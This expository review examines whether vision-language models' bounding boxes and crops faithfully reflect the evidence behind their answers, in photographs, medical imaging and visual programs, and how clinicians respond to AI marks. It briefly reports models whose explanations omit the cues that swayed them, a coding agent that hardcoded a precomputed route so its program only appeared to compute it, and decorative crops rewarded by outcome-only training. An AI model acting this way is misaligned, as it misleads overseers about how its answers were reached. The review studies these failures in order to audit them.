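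However, IoU is a poor measure of whether a patch is inside a box. A patch that lies entirely within a box 20 times its area has an IoU of 0.05. The paper gives a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049 as one of its examples of a mismatch, but that patch could be wholly inside the target. The share of each patch that lies inside the box would be a better measure. This problem doesn't affect patches with no overlap, and the paper reports several of those among the most influential tokens.

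Even when a token outside the box is influential, the model may not have used the pixels there. Tokens exchange information, so a background token may be storing information about the lady's shirt. The method can also miss evidence that is spread over many tokens. If 20 patches cover the shirt and the rest of the image remains noisy, restoring any one of them may have little effect.

Other work suggests that the object's own tokens do matter. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the wording of the prompt changed what the object's tokens encoded in later layers, so a token's position in the image does not fully determine its content. When the researchers prevented this change, the model became less confident in the correct answer.

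### Reading a box from the hidden state

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in a paper on what they call self-prediction residuals, compare what a model writes with what its internal state suggests just before writing. They give the model a phrase that identifies an object and ask for a box. At the last token of the prompt, they record the hidden state h, and they fit a linear map that predicts the model's own written box b from it. The map minimises

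Σ ‖Wh + c − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

where W and c are the values to fit and the second term discourages large weights. The fitting uses no annotated boxes. For a new image, the residual is 1 − IoU between the predicted and written boxes. If the hidden state points to the dog on the left and the model boxes the dog on the right, with an overlap of 0.1, the residual is 0.9.

The predicted boxes were rough. In three models, only 39% to 47% of them had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box, compared with 85% to 88% of the written boxes. Their disagreement with the written boxes still helped identify boxes drawn around the wrong object. If a person reviewed a fifth of the answers, chosen using an existing score based on hidden states, they would catch 50.5% of these errors on average over six models. Adding the residual raised this to 60.7%, but the share of all errors caught rose only from 51.8%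 to 52.4%. The residual therefore changed which errors the reviewer would find more than how many.

When a model boxed the wrong object, the box predicted from its hidden state tended to lie partway toward the right one. The hidden state therefore seems to hold location information that the written box does not reflect. Cui and colleagues caution that much of the signal comes from the item, since some images and phrases are hard. To control for this, they took items for which one model chose the right object and another the wrong one. They could identify the mistaken model from the residual in 60.8% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing.

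In these experiments, the box is the answer. When a trace instead ends in a written answer, agreement between the hidden state and the box would show that the model had encoded a location before it wrote the coordinates, but not that the location led to the answer. A network can contain information that the model can't use. *ResVision* (2026) trained a linear map to count objects from a model's image tokens, and the map recovered every count in the test. Given the same images, the language model counted correctly at least 93% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, 26.7% when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more objects than tokens. To show that a model uses the location in its hidden state, an experimenter would have to change that location and see whether the answer changes.

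## Medical images: whether the diagnosis follows the box, and what clinicians make of it

Medical images make it easier to test whether a model used the region it boxed, because radiologists can mark the region that matters and experimenters can then hide that region or give it to the model. But the boxes are harder for users to check. Anyone can confirm that a box contains a red umbrella, while even a doctor may be unsure whether a faint shadow on a lung is a tumour or two overlapping ribs. If a wrong diagnosis comes with a convincing box, a patient may miss necessary treatment or be treated for a disease they don't have.

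Doctors often follow wrong advice even without a box. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A box could help doctors notice such errors or make the errors more persuasive.

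### Expert boxes and reasoning steps in S-Chain

Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, built a dataset of about 12,000 brain MRI slices from 64 patients. Three doctors chose the slices, drew the boxes and wrote the reasoning, and the whole dataset took about 2,100 hours of expert work. Each example has four steps:

1. The coordinates of the regions that matter for diagnosing dementia.
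2. A description of what those regions show, such as shrinkage of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.
3. A grade on a standard scale that doctors use to rate such changes.
4. A label: no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia.

A model trained on these examples writes the steps in this order. Its boxes are numbers in the text, as in GRIT and TreeVGR.

ExGra-Med, a medical model with seven billion parameters, labelled 49.4% of the test slices correctly after training on the labels alone and 60.4% after training on all four steps. Le-Duc and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 produce boxes and reasoning, given the image and the correct label. Models trained on these did four to five percentage points worse than models trained on the doctors' annotations. The 1,542 test slices come from only nine patients, so all of these figures could be quite different with nine other patients.

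### Giving the model correct boxes

Le-Duc and colleagues gave ExGra-Med some of the experts' steps and had it generate the rest to find out which steps the diagnosis depends on.

| What the model received besides the image and question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% |
| Correct boxes, as coordinates in the text | 62% |
| Correct boxes, drawn on the image | 73% |
| Correct boxes and correct descriptions | 99% |

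Giving the model correct box coordinates barely helped, but drawing the same boxes on the image raised accuracy by about 13 points. Le-Duc and colleagues explain that with coordinates, the model named parts of the brain but made little use of the numbers, so its descriptions were often incomplete or invented. With drawn boxes, it described the abnormalities inside them. This fits the earlier results for photographs, where models made little use of coordinates for objects they could name. A drawn box also changes the pixels that the vision encoder processes.

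The drawn boxes may also have helped by indicating severity. If doctors draw larger boxes around more severe damage, a model could estimate severity from the size of the box without examining the tissue inside it. An experimenter could test this by drawing one patient's boxes on the scan of another patient with a different diagnosis. If the model's answer matched the first patient's diagnosis, it would be relying on the boxes.

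Le-Duc and colleagues take the 99% to mean that diagnosis is almost trivial once the description is right. But some descriptions come close to stating the diagnosis. One begins "No atrophy, no widening of the temporal horn", and a model could probably infer a label from that without the image. The result shows that the label follows the description but leaves open whether the description follows the box. The small gain from correct coordinates suggests that this second link is weak.

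The 99% may also depend on where the correct description appeared. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) changes one clinical attribute in a medical model's own reasoning and measures whether the answer changes too. The result depended mainly on how the researchers inserted the edited reasoning and where they placed it in the context. A model may therefore follow a description placed just before its answer more closely than it follows its own reasoning in ordinary use.

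### The model's own boxes

In a clinic, nobody supplies the correct boxes. ExGra-Med's own boxes had a mean IoU of only 0.25 with the experts' boxes, compared with 0.04 after training on GPT-4.1's examples. Replacing the model's boxes with correct ones raised accuracy by only about two points, so inaccurate boxes can't explain most of the wrong diagnoses.

Le-Duc and colleagues show cases where the model boxes the wrong region, reasons badly and gives the wrong label. They suggest that the first error leads to the other two, but a scan that is hard to read could cause all three. A better test would randomise each coordinate as the model writes it, which Yan, Xue and colleagues did with photographs, and count how many diagnoses change.

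Le-Duc and colleagues did change the boxes during training. When they paired each image with boxes from other images and left the other steps unchanged, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 55.4%. When they removed the boxes altogether, it fell to 44.4%. They conclude that accurate boxes are critical. Training with the right regions did give higher accuracy than training with the wrong ones, unlike in the 2020 experiments with HINT. But even boxes from other images raised accuracy by 11 points over training without boxes, compared with 16 points for the correct boxes.

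Brain slices resemble one another, so a box from another scan may often have landed near the right structure. That could account for some of the 11 points. The resemblance doesn't explain why the model trained without boxes, which had the experts' descriptions and grades to learn from, did worse than the model that had learned only the labels (49.4%). Differences between training runs, or some effect of the format, may be as large as the effect of the locations.

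Le-Duc and colleagues also tried to tie the descriptions to the boxed tissue. They averaged the model's hidden states over the description and penalised the model unless this average was more similar, by a set margin, to the image tokens inside the experts' boxes than to those outside. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.5%, but the gain may not have come from the boxes, because they also added a second penalty for similarity between descriptions of different diagnoses.

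### Hiding the region that radiologists marked

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether medical models depend on the marked region at all. They divided chest X-rays into a 16 × 16 grid, blanked out one square at a time and recorded how much each model's preference for its answer changed. For MedGemma, a medical model with four billion parameters, about 15% of the total effect fell inside the radiologists' boxes. For LLaVA-RAD, it was 0.5%, and the model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it had only the text. Even if such a model drew a perfect box around the heart, the box would have almost nothing to do with its diagnosis.

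They also tested CheXagent, a model specialised for chest X-rays, by hiding either the radiologists' box or a random region of the same size. On the VinDr-CXR dataset, hiding the box reduced the model's preference for its answer by 0.57 more than hiding the random region did. On PadChest, the difference was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model evidently relied on the marked region in one dataset but not detectably in the other, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own images.

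Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that heatmaps made from the models' attention are not faithful either. In MedGemma, the attention on each square correlated slightly negatively with the effect of hiding it. They add that none of the heatmaps from vision-language models placed more than 22% of its weight inside radiologists' outlines. That figure is weaker evidence, because one of the two X-ray classifiers they used as positive controls reached only 21%.

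*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to single phrases in a model's report. A program finds the region that a phrase seems to describe, disrupts that part of the image and asks the model again. If "enlarged heart" stays in the report after the heart is made unrecognisable, the model probably didn't base the phrase on that region. The method treats the box as a hypothesis to test, because the program that places it can also be wrong.

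Accuracy on medical benchmarks can't replace such tests. Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that models trained by reinforcement learning on text alone can match models trained with images. They propose replacing each question's image with a blank one and with one from another question, then counting how often a model describes visual findings but gives the same answer whichever image it receives.

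### Do written explanations mention what changed the answer?

A diagnosis can also depend on something outside the image. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to chest X-rays and the accompanying text, some of which planted cues to an answer. They scored six models' written explanations on clinical fidelity, whether the explanations identified what had influenced the answer, and whether they expressed appropriate confidence.

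Four radiologists helped check the scoring. Their agreement with the scores was 0.67 for attribution, 0.39 for fidelity and 0.09 for confidence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The attribution scores are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the confidence scores are of little use.

Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open models 1.4%, although some open models answered just as accurately. Their fidelity scores were closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Even the proprietary models usually failed to mention what had influenced their answers, much as language models outside medicine often fail to mention planted hints. Moll and colleagues also found that a model could acknowledge a cue without grounding its explanation properly.

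Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, but a box can only mark evidence in the image. Suppose a referral note says "suspected pneumonia", and the model agrees because of the note but draws a box around a patch of lung. The box won't tell a doctor anything about the note's influence. To detect that influence, someone would have to run the model again without the note.

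### Heatmaps and written explanations for 85 practitioners

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested how explanations affect the people who use them. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays, with 20 in each of four conditions:

- the AI's suggested finding alone
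- the suggestion with a heatmap of influential regions
- the suggestion with a written explanation
- the suggestion with both

The participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made every suggestion. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct. Three radiologists also rated the clinical accuracy of each explanation from 1 to 7. This rating is separate from faithfulness, which the study did not measure.

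Over all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people with only written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people with both written explanations and heatmaps, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with heatmaps alone. Written explanations led people to agree with the AI more often overall, in 67.3% of cases compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of explanation. This helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, where people with written explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than people with heatmaps.

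The participants did not notice this effect. They liked written explanations best and heatmaps least, and they judged the system with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations.

Explanations helped mainly when their quality matched the quality of the advice. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and its poor explanation helped people spot the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly, and people tended to agree with the AI. An explanation can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong, for example if it correctly describes a shadow that has a different cause.

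When the explanation's quality matched the advice, people with both the heatmap and the text were 6.3 points more accurate than people with no explanation. When it did not match, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Many of these differences are significant only at the usual 5% level, and the study made many comparisons, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

### Right, wrong and missing boxes

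A box is more definite than a heatmap. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested boxes directly in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. Three radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses in 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. They believed the boxes came from an AI system that was right on 80% of X-rays with a nodule and 80% of those without one, but the researchers had arranged the boxes themselves to produce those rates.

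The table gives each radiologist's accuracy without boxes, then with them. It leaves out 12 X-rays that had an unmarked nodule and a false box elsewhere.

| X-rays | Number | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule with a correct box | 96 | 69.8% → 83.3% | 82.3% → 99.0% | 63.5% → 85.4% |
| Nodule with no box | 12 | 58.3% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 16.7% | 41.7% → 58.3% |
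| No nodule, false box | 12 | 100% → 91.7% | 58.3% → 16.7% | 100% → 83.3% |
| No nodule, no box | 48 | 93.8% → 72.9% | 64.6% → 97.9% | 95.8% → 87.5% |

Correct boxes helped all three radiologists, and false boxes misled all three to some extent. Radiologist 2 agreed with the boxes on 94.6% of the X-rays, finding 80.8% of the nodules and correctly clearing 81.7% of the other X-rays, almost exactly the same as the boxes alone. The other two disagreed with the boxes more often and rejected most of the false ones. With only three readers and 12 X-rays in each group of errors, these results show how much individuals can differ, but not how common each pattern is.

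An eye tracker recorded where the radiologists looked. On X-rays with a correct box, they reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than without one, looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer, covered more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer overall. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding quickly and then verifying thoroughly. But the session with boxes always came first, so practice may explain why the radiologists took less time overall in the session without them. The main analysis also left out false boxes, where careful checking matters most.

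Experience seems to help readers reject false AI marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI annotations. When the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

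### Does the box have to be precise?

If people use boxes mainly to find things, small position errors may not matter much. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) asked online participants to count sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs. About 36 people saw each version of the photographs, and those whose version had boxes or dots then rated their trust in the system that had supposedly drawn the markings.

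| What participants saw | Average counting error | Average time | Trust, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 3.7 | 18.6 s | – |
| Exact boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 63.7 |
| Boxes shifted to an IoU of 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 62.5 |
| Twice as many boxes, half of them false | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 28.8 |
| Half of the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 23.9 |
| A dot on each creature | 0.7 | 15.8 s | 57.7 |

Shifting the boxes had no significant effect on accuracy or trust, although people took about 12 seconds longer. Extra and missing boxes increased errors and more than halved trust. De Witte and colleagues suggest that people may have counted the boxes without paying much attention to their exact positions. Dots worked better than boxes, perhaps because overlapping boxes form new rectangles that people can mistake for additional boxes.

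For a counting task, then, IoU is a poor measure of how useful a box is to a person. This may not apply to a scan, where a box shifted by half its width could miss a small nodule and include a harmless blood vessel. The participants could also recognise a fish, so they could tell when a box was empty or a fish had no box, but doctors often can't make the same check when looking at faint shadows.

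### When a box helps a person catch an error

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations still help people who are unsure of the answer. Two hundred participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, with suggestions from an AI. About half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI most. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

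The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five options. If 84% choose the same profession, the score is 0.2.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw the AI's answers without them. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights seemed to increase agreement slightly. This change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement but not for accuracy. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights agreed with the wrong answer more often than people who had no AI. Zhang and colleagues think that people need a fairly good idea of the answer before they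 can use an explanation to check it. The highlights were on words, but the same probably applies to boxes. An experienced radiologist can look inside a box that the AI has wrongly labelled a nodule, recognise overlapping ribs and reject the finding, but a student may not recognise them.

The box must also look suspicious more often when the diagnosis is wrong, or it won't help a doctor spot errors. Suppose a system misdiagnoses 300 of 1,000 scans, and its boxes look suspicious on 60% of those scans and 10% of the other 700. A doctor will then see 250 suspicious boxes, 180 of them with wrong diagnoses, so the chance of an error is 72% when the box looks suspicious, compared with 30% across all scans. But if 10% of boxes look suspicious whether or not the diagnosis is right, the chance of an error is still 30% when the box looks suspicious.

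Training a model to put its boxes where experts would could make the boxes land on the right part of the body even when the model took its diagnosis from a referral note. A box that faithfully showed which part of the image the model used would be more likely to reveal that it relied on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray. It would not reveal that the model had looked in the right place but misread what was there, so the doctor would still have to interpret the region independently.

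Findings that the system misses are harder for doctors to catch, because there is no box to inspect. Radiologist 2 found 8 of the 12 nodules the system had not boxed when reading without it, but only 2 when reading with it. Matsumoto and colleagues note that some systems show their marks only after the doctor has searched the image alone. This lets the doctor look for what the system missed before the marks draw attention elsewhere.

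## Systems built so that the answer depends on the selected region

Nobody can run an intervention on every image a model handles, but a developer could reduce the need for interventions by giving the component that produces the answer only the selected region of the image. That region is then the only visual evidence the component could have used.

The strongest argument for treating a region as an explanation is that the system was built so that its answer depends on that region. This argument rests on how the parts of the system connect, not on a change in average accuracy. Let x be the image, q the question and r(x, q) the region the system selects. In a strict design, the answer is f(q, r(x, q)), so pixels outside the region can affect the answer only by changing which region the system selects. In the crop-and-zoom systems, the answer is f(q, x, r(x, q)), so the model can also get the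 answer from the rest of the image.

A strict design rules out other visual evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the region affected the answer. If a system crops the umbrella and passes only the crop to a second model, that model might still answer "red" because most umbrellas in its training photographs were red.

### Boxes as variables in a program

Visual programs come close to the strict design. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which uses the language model GPT-3 to turn an instruction into a short program. Each line calls one of 20 modules, such as an object detector, a cropping function or a model that answers simple questions about images. An interpreter runs the lines in order and stores each result as a variable that later lines can use. GPT-3 never receives the image, so it can't work out the answer from the picture and write it into the program.

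*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses OpenAI's code-writing model Codex to write ordinary Python programs. The researchers claim that this "guarantees faithfulness by construction", because the program builds the answer from intermediate values that a user can inspect. In earlier modular systems, all the modules were trained together, and a module named "find" did not necessarily learn to find things. ViperGPT's modules are separate models that other researchers had already trained for each job.

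One of their examples is a photograph of children and muffins, with the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" ViperGPT answers it in four steps:

1. Codex receives the question and a description of the available functions, and writes the program.
2. The detector searches the image for "muffin" and returns eight boxes.
3. The detector searches for "kid" and returns two boxes.
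4. Python counts the boxes in each list and divides, dropping any remainder: 8 // 2 = 4.

Anyone can work out what the program would have answered with different boxes.

| Change to the boxes | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 // 2 | 4 |
| The detector misses a muffin | 7 // 2 | 3 |
| The detector boxes one muffin twice | 9 // 2 | 4 |
| The detector misses a child | 8 // 1 | 8 |

The trace fully explains how the program got from eight boxes and two boxes to the answer 4. It also lets a reader catch the duplicate box in the third row, which can't be seen from the answer alone. It doesn't explain why the detector labeled each patch a muffin. The detector works on the whole image, so a baking tray around a blurry object may have led to that label. The program Codex wrote shows that "fair" was treated as equal shares, so a user who knows that one child has already eaten three muffins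 can object.

Other programs include steps that are harder to inspect. To find a "drink with zero alcohol", ViperGPT queries a vision-language model for the name of each drink, then queries GPT-3 about whether a drink with that name contains alcohol. The trace shows both models' outputs but not how the models produced them. Another program, for a question about a boy in a video, uses the whole frame if the detector finds no boy. The selected region can therefore be the entire frame, so a reader has to check which branch of the code ran.

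Surís and colleagues also replaced one module at a time with a version that returns no information, such as a detector that always returns the full image, and measured how much worse the programs became at locating a described object. The vision modules and the Python functions mattered about equally. This test measures what a module contributes on average, while the muffin calculation shows what each box contributed to one answer.

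A faithful trace is also useful when the answer is wrong. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 traces for each task and found that incorrect programs were the leading source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of the samples. For two other tasks, they used the traces to reword the instructions. The F1 score for tagging people and objects rose from 63.7% to 75.7%, and accuracy on image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. Rewording the instructions without looking at the traces might have produced some of the same improvement.

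The design can reduce accuracy. VisProg judged 62.4% of statements about pairs of images correctly, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on that task.

### When the model that writes the program has seen the image

Some later work keeps VisProg's division of labour. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes the programs, and separate models locate objects and answer questions. *PyVision* (2025) drops the fixed set of modules and has a multimodal model write its own tools for each image and question. This is more flexible, but the model that writes the code also sees the image, so it could work out the answer first and write a program that only prints it.

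*Solve Vision with Code* (2026) tests for this in coding agents that solve visual puzzles by writing programs that draw the solution. In one puzzle, the agent has to draw a red ring around the second largest of several circles. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, identified "the medium-sized circle at the lower right" in its message, but its program measured the circles when it ran instead of using that description. The researchers confirmed this by running the same program on another image, with four circles instead of three. Of the 15 programs that closed agents wrote for this puzzle, 12 marked the correct circle in the new image, three crashed, and none drew its old answer.

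In a program for a route-finding puzzle, by contrast, the agent had read the image itself, worked out a route and written the route's nine corner cells into the code as fixed values. The video looked the same as one from a program that simulates the task. The code shows how the route was drawn, but the agent had chosen the route before the program ran.

*pySpatial* (2026), which generates Python programs to answer questions about 3D scenes, calls these programs "inherently interpretable" because researchers can inspect, debug and modify them. But as the route puzzle shows, a reader also has to check whether the values in a program came from a measurement or from the model that wrote the program. One easy way to check is to run the program on a second image.

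*VisualCoding* (2026) uses stored programs that take an image and return a measured value along with diagnostic information. If a program fails, the system can't bypass it by answering directly.

### Replaying the chosen region in VGR

VGR replays stored image features when the model writes a box, so the chosen region always changes what the model receives. But the tokens for the full image also stay in the context, so the design does not strictly require the answer to depend on that region.

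Wang and colleagues compared VGR with a version without replay and with a baseline that compresses image tokens the same way but was not trained on VGR's reasoning data. They used MMStar, a general test of visual reasoning, and two benchmarks with questions about charts and scanned documents.

| Model | MMStar | ChartQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.2% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| VGR without replay | 39.7% | 66.2% | 73.2% |
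| VGR | 41.7% | 67.7% | 73.7% |

On ChartQA, VGR gained 9 points over the baseline, and 7.5 of them remained without the replay, so most of the improvement there seems to come from the training data. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the model behind the MMStar and ChartQA scores without the replay. It says once that the model writes boxes but receives no features for them, and once that it does no grounding at all. The scores would isolate the effect of the replay only if the first description is correct.

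Wang and colleagues also replaced the chosen regions with random ones and report that performance fell, which would suggest that the replayed content matters. However, their figures for this test can't be right. They list 72.6% on MMStar with random regions, 31 points above the intact model's 41.7%. All twelve figures also appear elsewhere in the paper, under different benchmark names, as results of an experiment on training data. The size of the drop is therefore unknown.

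### Separating the search from the answer

*Perceive-to-Reason* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into two runs of the same model. In the first run, the model is a "Perceiver" that receives the image and question and returns boxes. A program draws the boxes on the image and crops the regions inside the first three. In the second run, the model is a "Reasoner" that receives the question, the marked image and the crops, and writes the answer.

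The Perceiver can pass information to the Reasoner only through the boxes. The Reasoner doesn't receive the Perceiver's text, so leftover text can't supply the answer as it could in the crop-swapping experiments on DeepEyes. But the Reasoner has the full image, so it can find evidence that the Perceiver missed.

Li and colleagues trained the Perceiver and the Reasoner in turn, keeping one fixed while training the other. To train the Perceiver, they sampled eight sets of boxes for each question and rewarded the sets from which the fixed Reasoner answered correctly. They used no annotated boxes. The table compares the original Qwen3-VL-4B with the trained model, P2R-4B, on V*.

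| Boxes available | Qwen3-VL-4B | P2R-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run, ordinary reasoning) | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| The model's own | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| Correct boxes | 90.6% | 93.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the trained Perceiver can accurately identify the key regions. V* has 191 questions, so the gap between 93.2% and 93.7% is a single question. But P2R-4B answers 84.8% of the questions correctly without any boxes, so it could still get most of them right with poor boxes. Better evidence is that, during the Perceiver's training, the centres of its boxes fell inside the annotated regions more often and the boxes' IoU with those regions rose.

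Random boxes lowered accuracy, so the Reasoner responds to the boxes it receives, unlike most models that write coordinates into their text. Part of the drop may come from the prompt, which states that the key regions "have been highlighted and cropped for you" even when the boxes are random. This may have led the Reasoner to rely more on the highlighted regions than on what it could find in the full image.

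### Does robustness to bad boxes weaken the explanation?

Random boxes lowered P2R-4B's accuracy much less than the original model's. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for accuracy. But it may make the boxes a worse explanation of the model's reasoning, depending on what the model learned.

The Reasoner may have learned to check the boxes against the full image and disregard bad ones, while still relying on good ones. Or it may have learned to answer from the full image and need the boxes less in general, so that even an accurate box would explain less about its answer than before.

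The scores in the table support the first possibility. If training had made the model rely less on boxes, correct boxes should have helped it less afterwards. They raised accuracy by 8.9 points both before training (from 81.7% to 90.6%) and after it (from 84.8% to 93.7%). Each increase is a net gain of only 17 questions, and different questions may have benefited each time, but there is no sign that the model became more resistant to bad boxes by relying less on good ones.

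Robustness makes an individual trace harder to interpret. When the Perceiver boxes the wrong object but the Reasoner answers correctly, the user sees a box that did not supply the answer, and the system does not warn them. In the muffin program, by contrast, missing one child changes the answer from 4 to 8. A developer who wants the most correct answers will prefer the robust system, but an auditor may prefer one that fails when its evidence is wrong or reports when it has disregarded a box.

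Giving the Reasoner only the crops would make Perceive-to-Reason a strict design. If accuracy stayed near 93%, the crops would be enough for nearly all the answers. Accuracy would probably fall on questions about position, because two separate crops don't show which object is on the left.

### What the region leaves unexplained

In two of Li and colleagues' failure cases, the model finds the right object but still answers incorrectly. In one, the Perceiver boxes a clock tower, and the crop clearly shows the clock face. The hour hand points to 11, but the Reasoner reads it as pointing to 12. The box correctly shows where the evidence was but doesn't show the misreading. Even when the answer is correct, a box around a clock doesn't show whether the model used the hands or something else about the face. To find out, an experimenter would have to move one hand and leave everything else in the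 crop unchanged.

In the other case, the question is where a river lies in an aerial picture. The river runs down the left side, but the Perceiver boxes only the part near the top. The Reasoner then places the river in the upper left and can't choose between the options "left" and "upper". It used the position of the box as evidence, as well as the pixels inside it.

The choice of boxes could even reveal the answer. Suppose the question is which of two men is taller, and the Perceiver boxes only one of them. The Reasoner could name that man without comparing their heights. The Perceiver would have compared them in the first run, which outputs boxes and labels but no reasons for choosing them. The training reward would not discourage this, because it depends only on the final answer. An experimenter could test for it by boxing the other man instead and checking whether the answer switches.

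The model can also still get evidence from the full image. When Li and colleagues tried a different training algorithm, the Perceiver soon drew only one box per image. Accuracy on V*'s questions about object positions was 85.8%, compared with 94.7% for P2R-4B. They attribute the difference to the missing second box, which suggests that the boxes matter for these questions. But the model still did about as well as the original Qwen3-VL-4B did without any boxes (85.5%). It must have relied heavily on the rest of the image or on guessing.

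Visual programs can prevent a model from using the rest of the image, but not from guessing a common answer. One of VisProg's example questions is about the colour of the curtain to the right of a mirror. The program finds the mirror, crops the image to the area on its right and passes only that crop to ViLT, a question-answering model. ViLT was trained on the VQA v2 dataset, where it could have learned which answers are common. If it answers "white", it may have used the curtain in the crop or guessed because many curtains are white. Replacing the crop with one that shows a green curtain would distinguish the two.

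## Training models to rely on the regions they show

To make answers depend on the regions a model shows, most researchers have changed the training and left the full image in the context. They reward better crops, hide the evidence in some training images, or choose questions that the model can't answer without zooming. These methods have improved what models crop and what they write about their crops, but there is much less evidence that the answers now depend on the crops.

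### Why a correct answer teaches so little about the crop

An outcome-only reward scores only the final answer. Suppose a model makes four attempts to name the colour of a green cart, earns one point for each correct answer, and is right three times. Group-based reinforcement learning compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, which is 0.75.

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Difference from average |
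|---|---|---|---|
| Crops the cart and reads the colour from the crop | Green | 1 | +0.25 |
| Settles on "green" from the full image, then crops the cart | Green | 1 | +0.25 |
| Settles on "green" from the full image, then crops the pavement | Green | 1 | +0.25 |
| Crops the cart and misreads the colour | Black | 0 | −0.75 |

Training makes the three correct attempts more likely by the same amount, although only one of them used its crop. The crop in the second row shows the right object but is decorative, because the answer doesn't depend on it. DeepEyes' bonus for cropping and answering correctly would not favor the attempt that used its crop, because all three would earn it.

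Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that outcome-only rewards cause decorative crops. In *From Illusion to Intention*, they call the outcome-only signal "fundamentally indiscriminate" and argue that it can even discourage cropping. A search over several crops can go wrong at many points, so a model may get more reward by guessing from a familiar pattern.

The explanation remains a hypothesis, because no published experiment seems to have trained two otherwise identical models and rewarded only one for using its crops. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) instead compares matched training runs in which the tool returned either the crop or only a line of text saying that the system had skipped the image. The model that never received a crop did at least as well, so a model in this set-up could earn the answer reward without seeing any crops. The model that did receive crops stopped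 using the tool by step 300, though the paper cautions that this does not directly prove how training caused the change.

Rewarding models for cropping more often doesn't solve the problem either. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus for tool use raised the share of attempts with a tool call from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy barely improved.

### Rewarding crops that contain the target

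Hou, Xu and colleagues reward the crop itself. Their model, which Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *CodeV*, writes Python code to crop and process images. It first imitates 333,000 worked examples and then goes through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = λ_acc × answer score + λ_tool × average crop score

The weight on the crops, λ_tool, is smaller than the weight on the answer. A judge model receives the question and the crop, but not CodeV's code or reasoning. It scores the crop 1 if it clearly shows at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Hou and colleagues had tried judging the code and reasoning directly, but found this unreliable and expensive.

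The test of faithfulness is much like the reward. GPT-4o checks each crop, and a correct answer counts as faithful if any crop clearly shows any object that the question mentions. On V*, CodeV gave faithful correct answers to 68.0% of the questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes and 34.1% for Pixel Reasoner. CodeV and DeepEyes were equally accurate, at 84.8%. On the 8K images of HR-Bench, CodeV answered 71.3% of the questions correctly but met the faithfulness test on only 13.3%.

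These results show that CodeV learned to make the kind of crop its training rewarded. The standard is also lenient. If the question is whether a mailbox is to the left of a woman, a crop that shows only the woman is enough.

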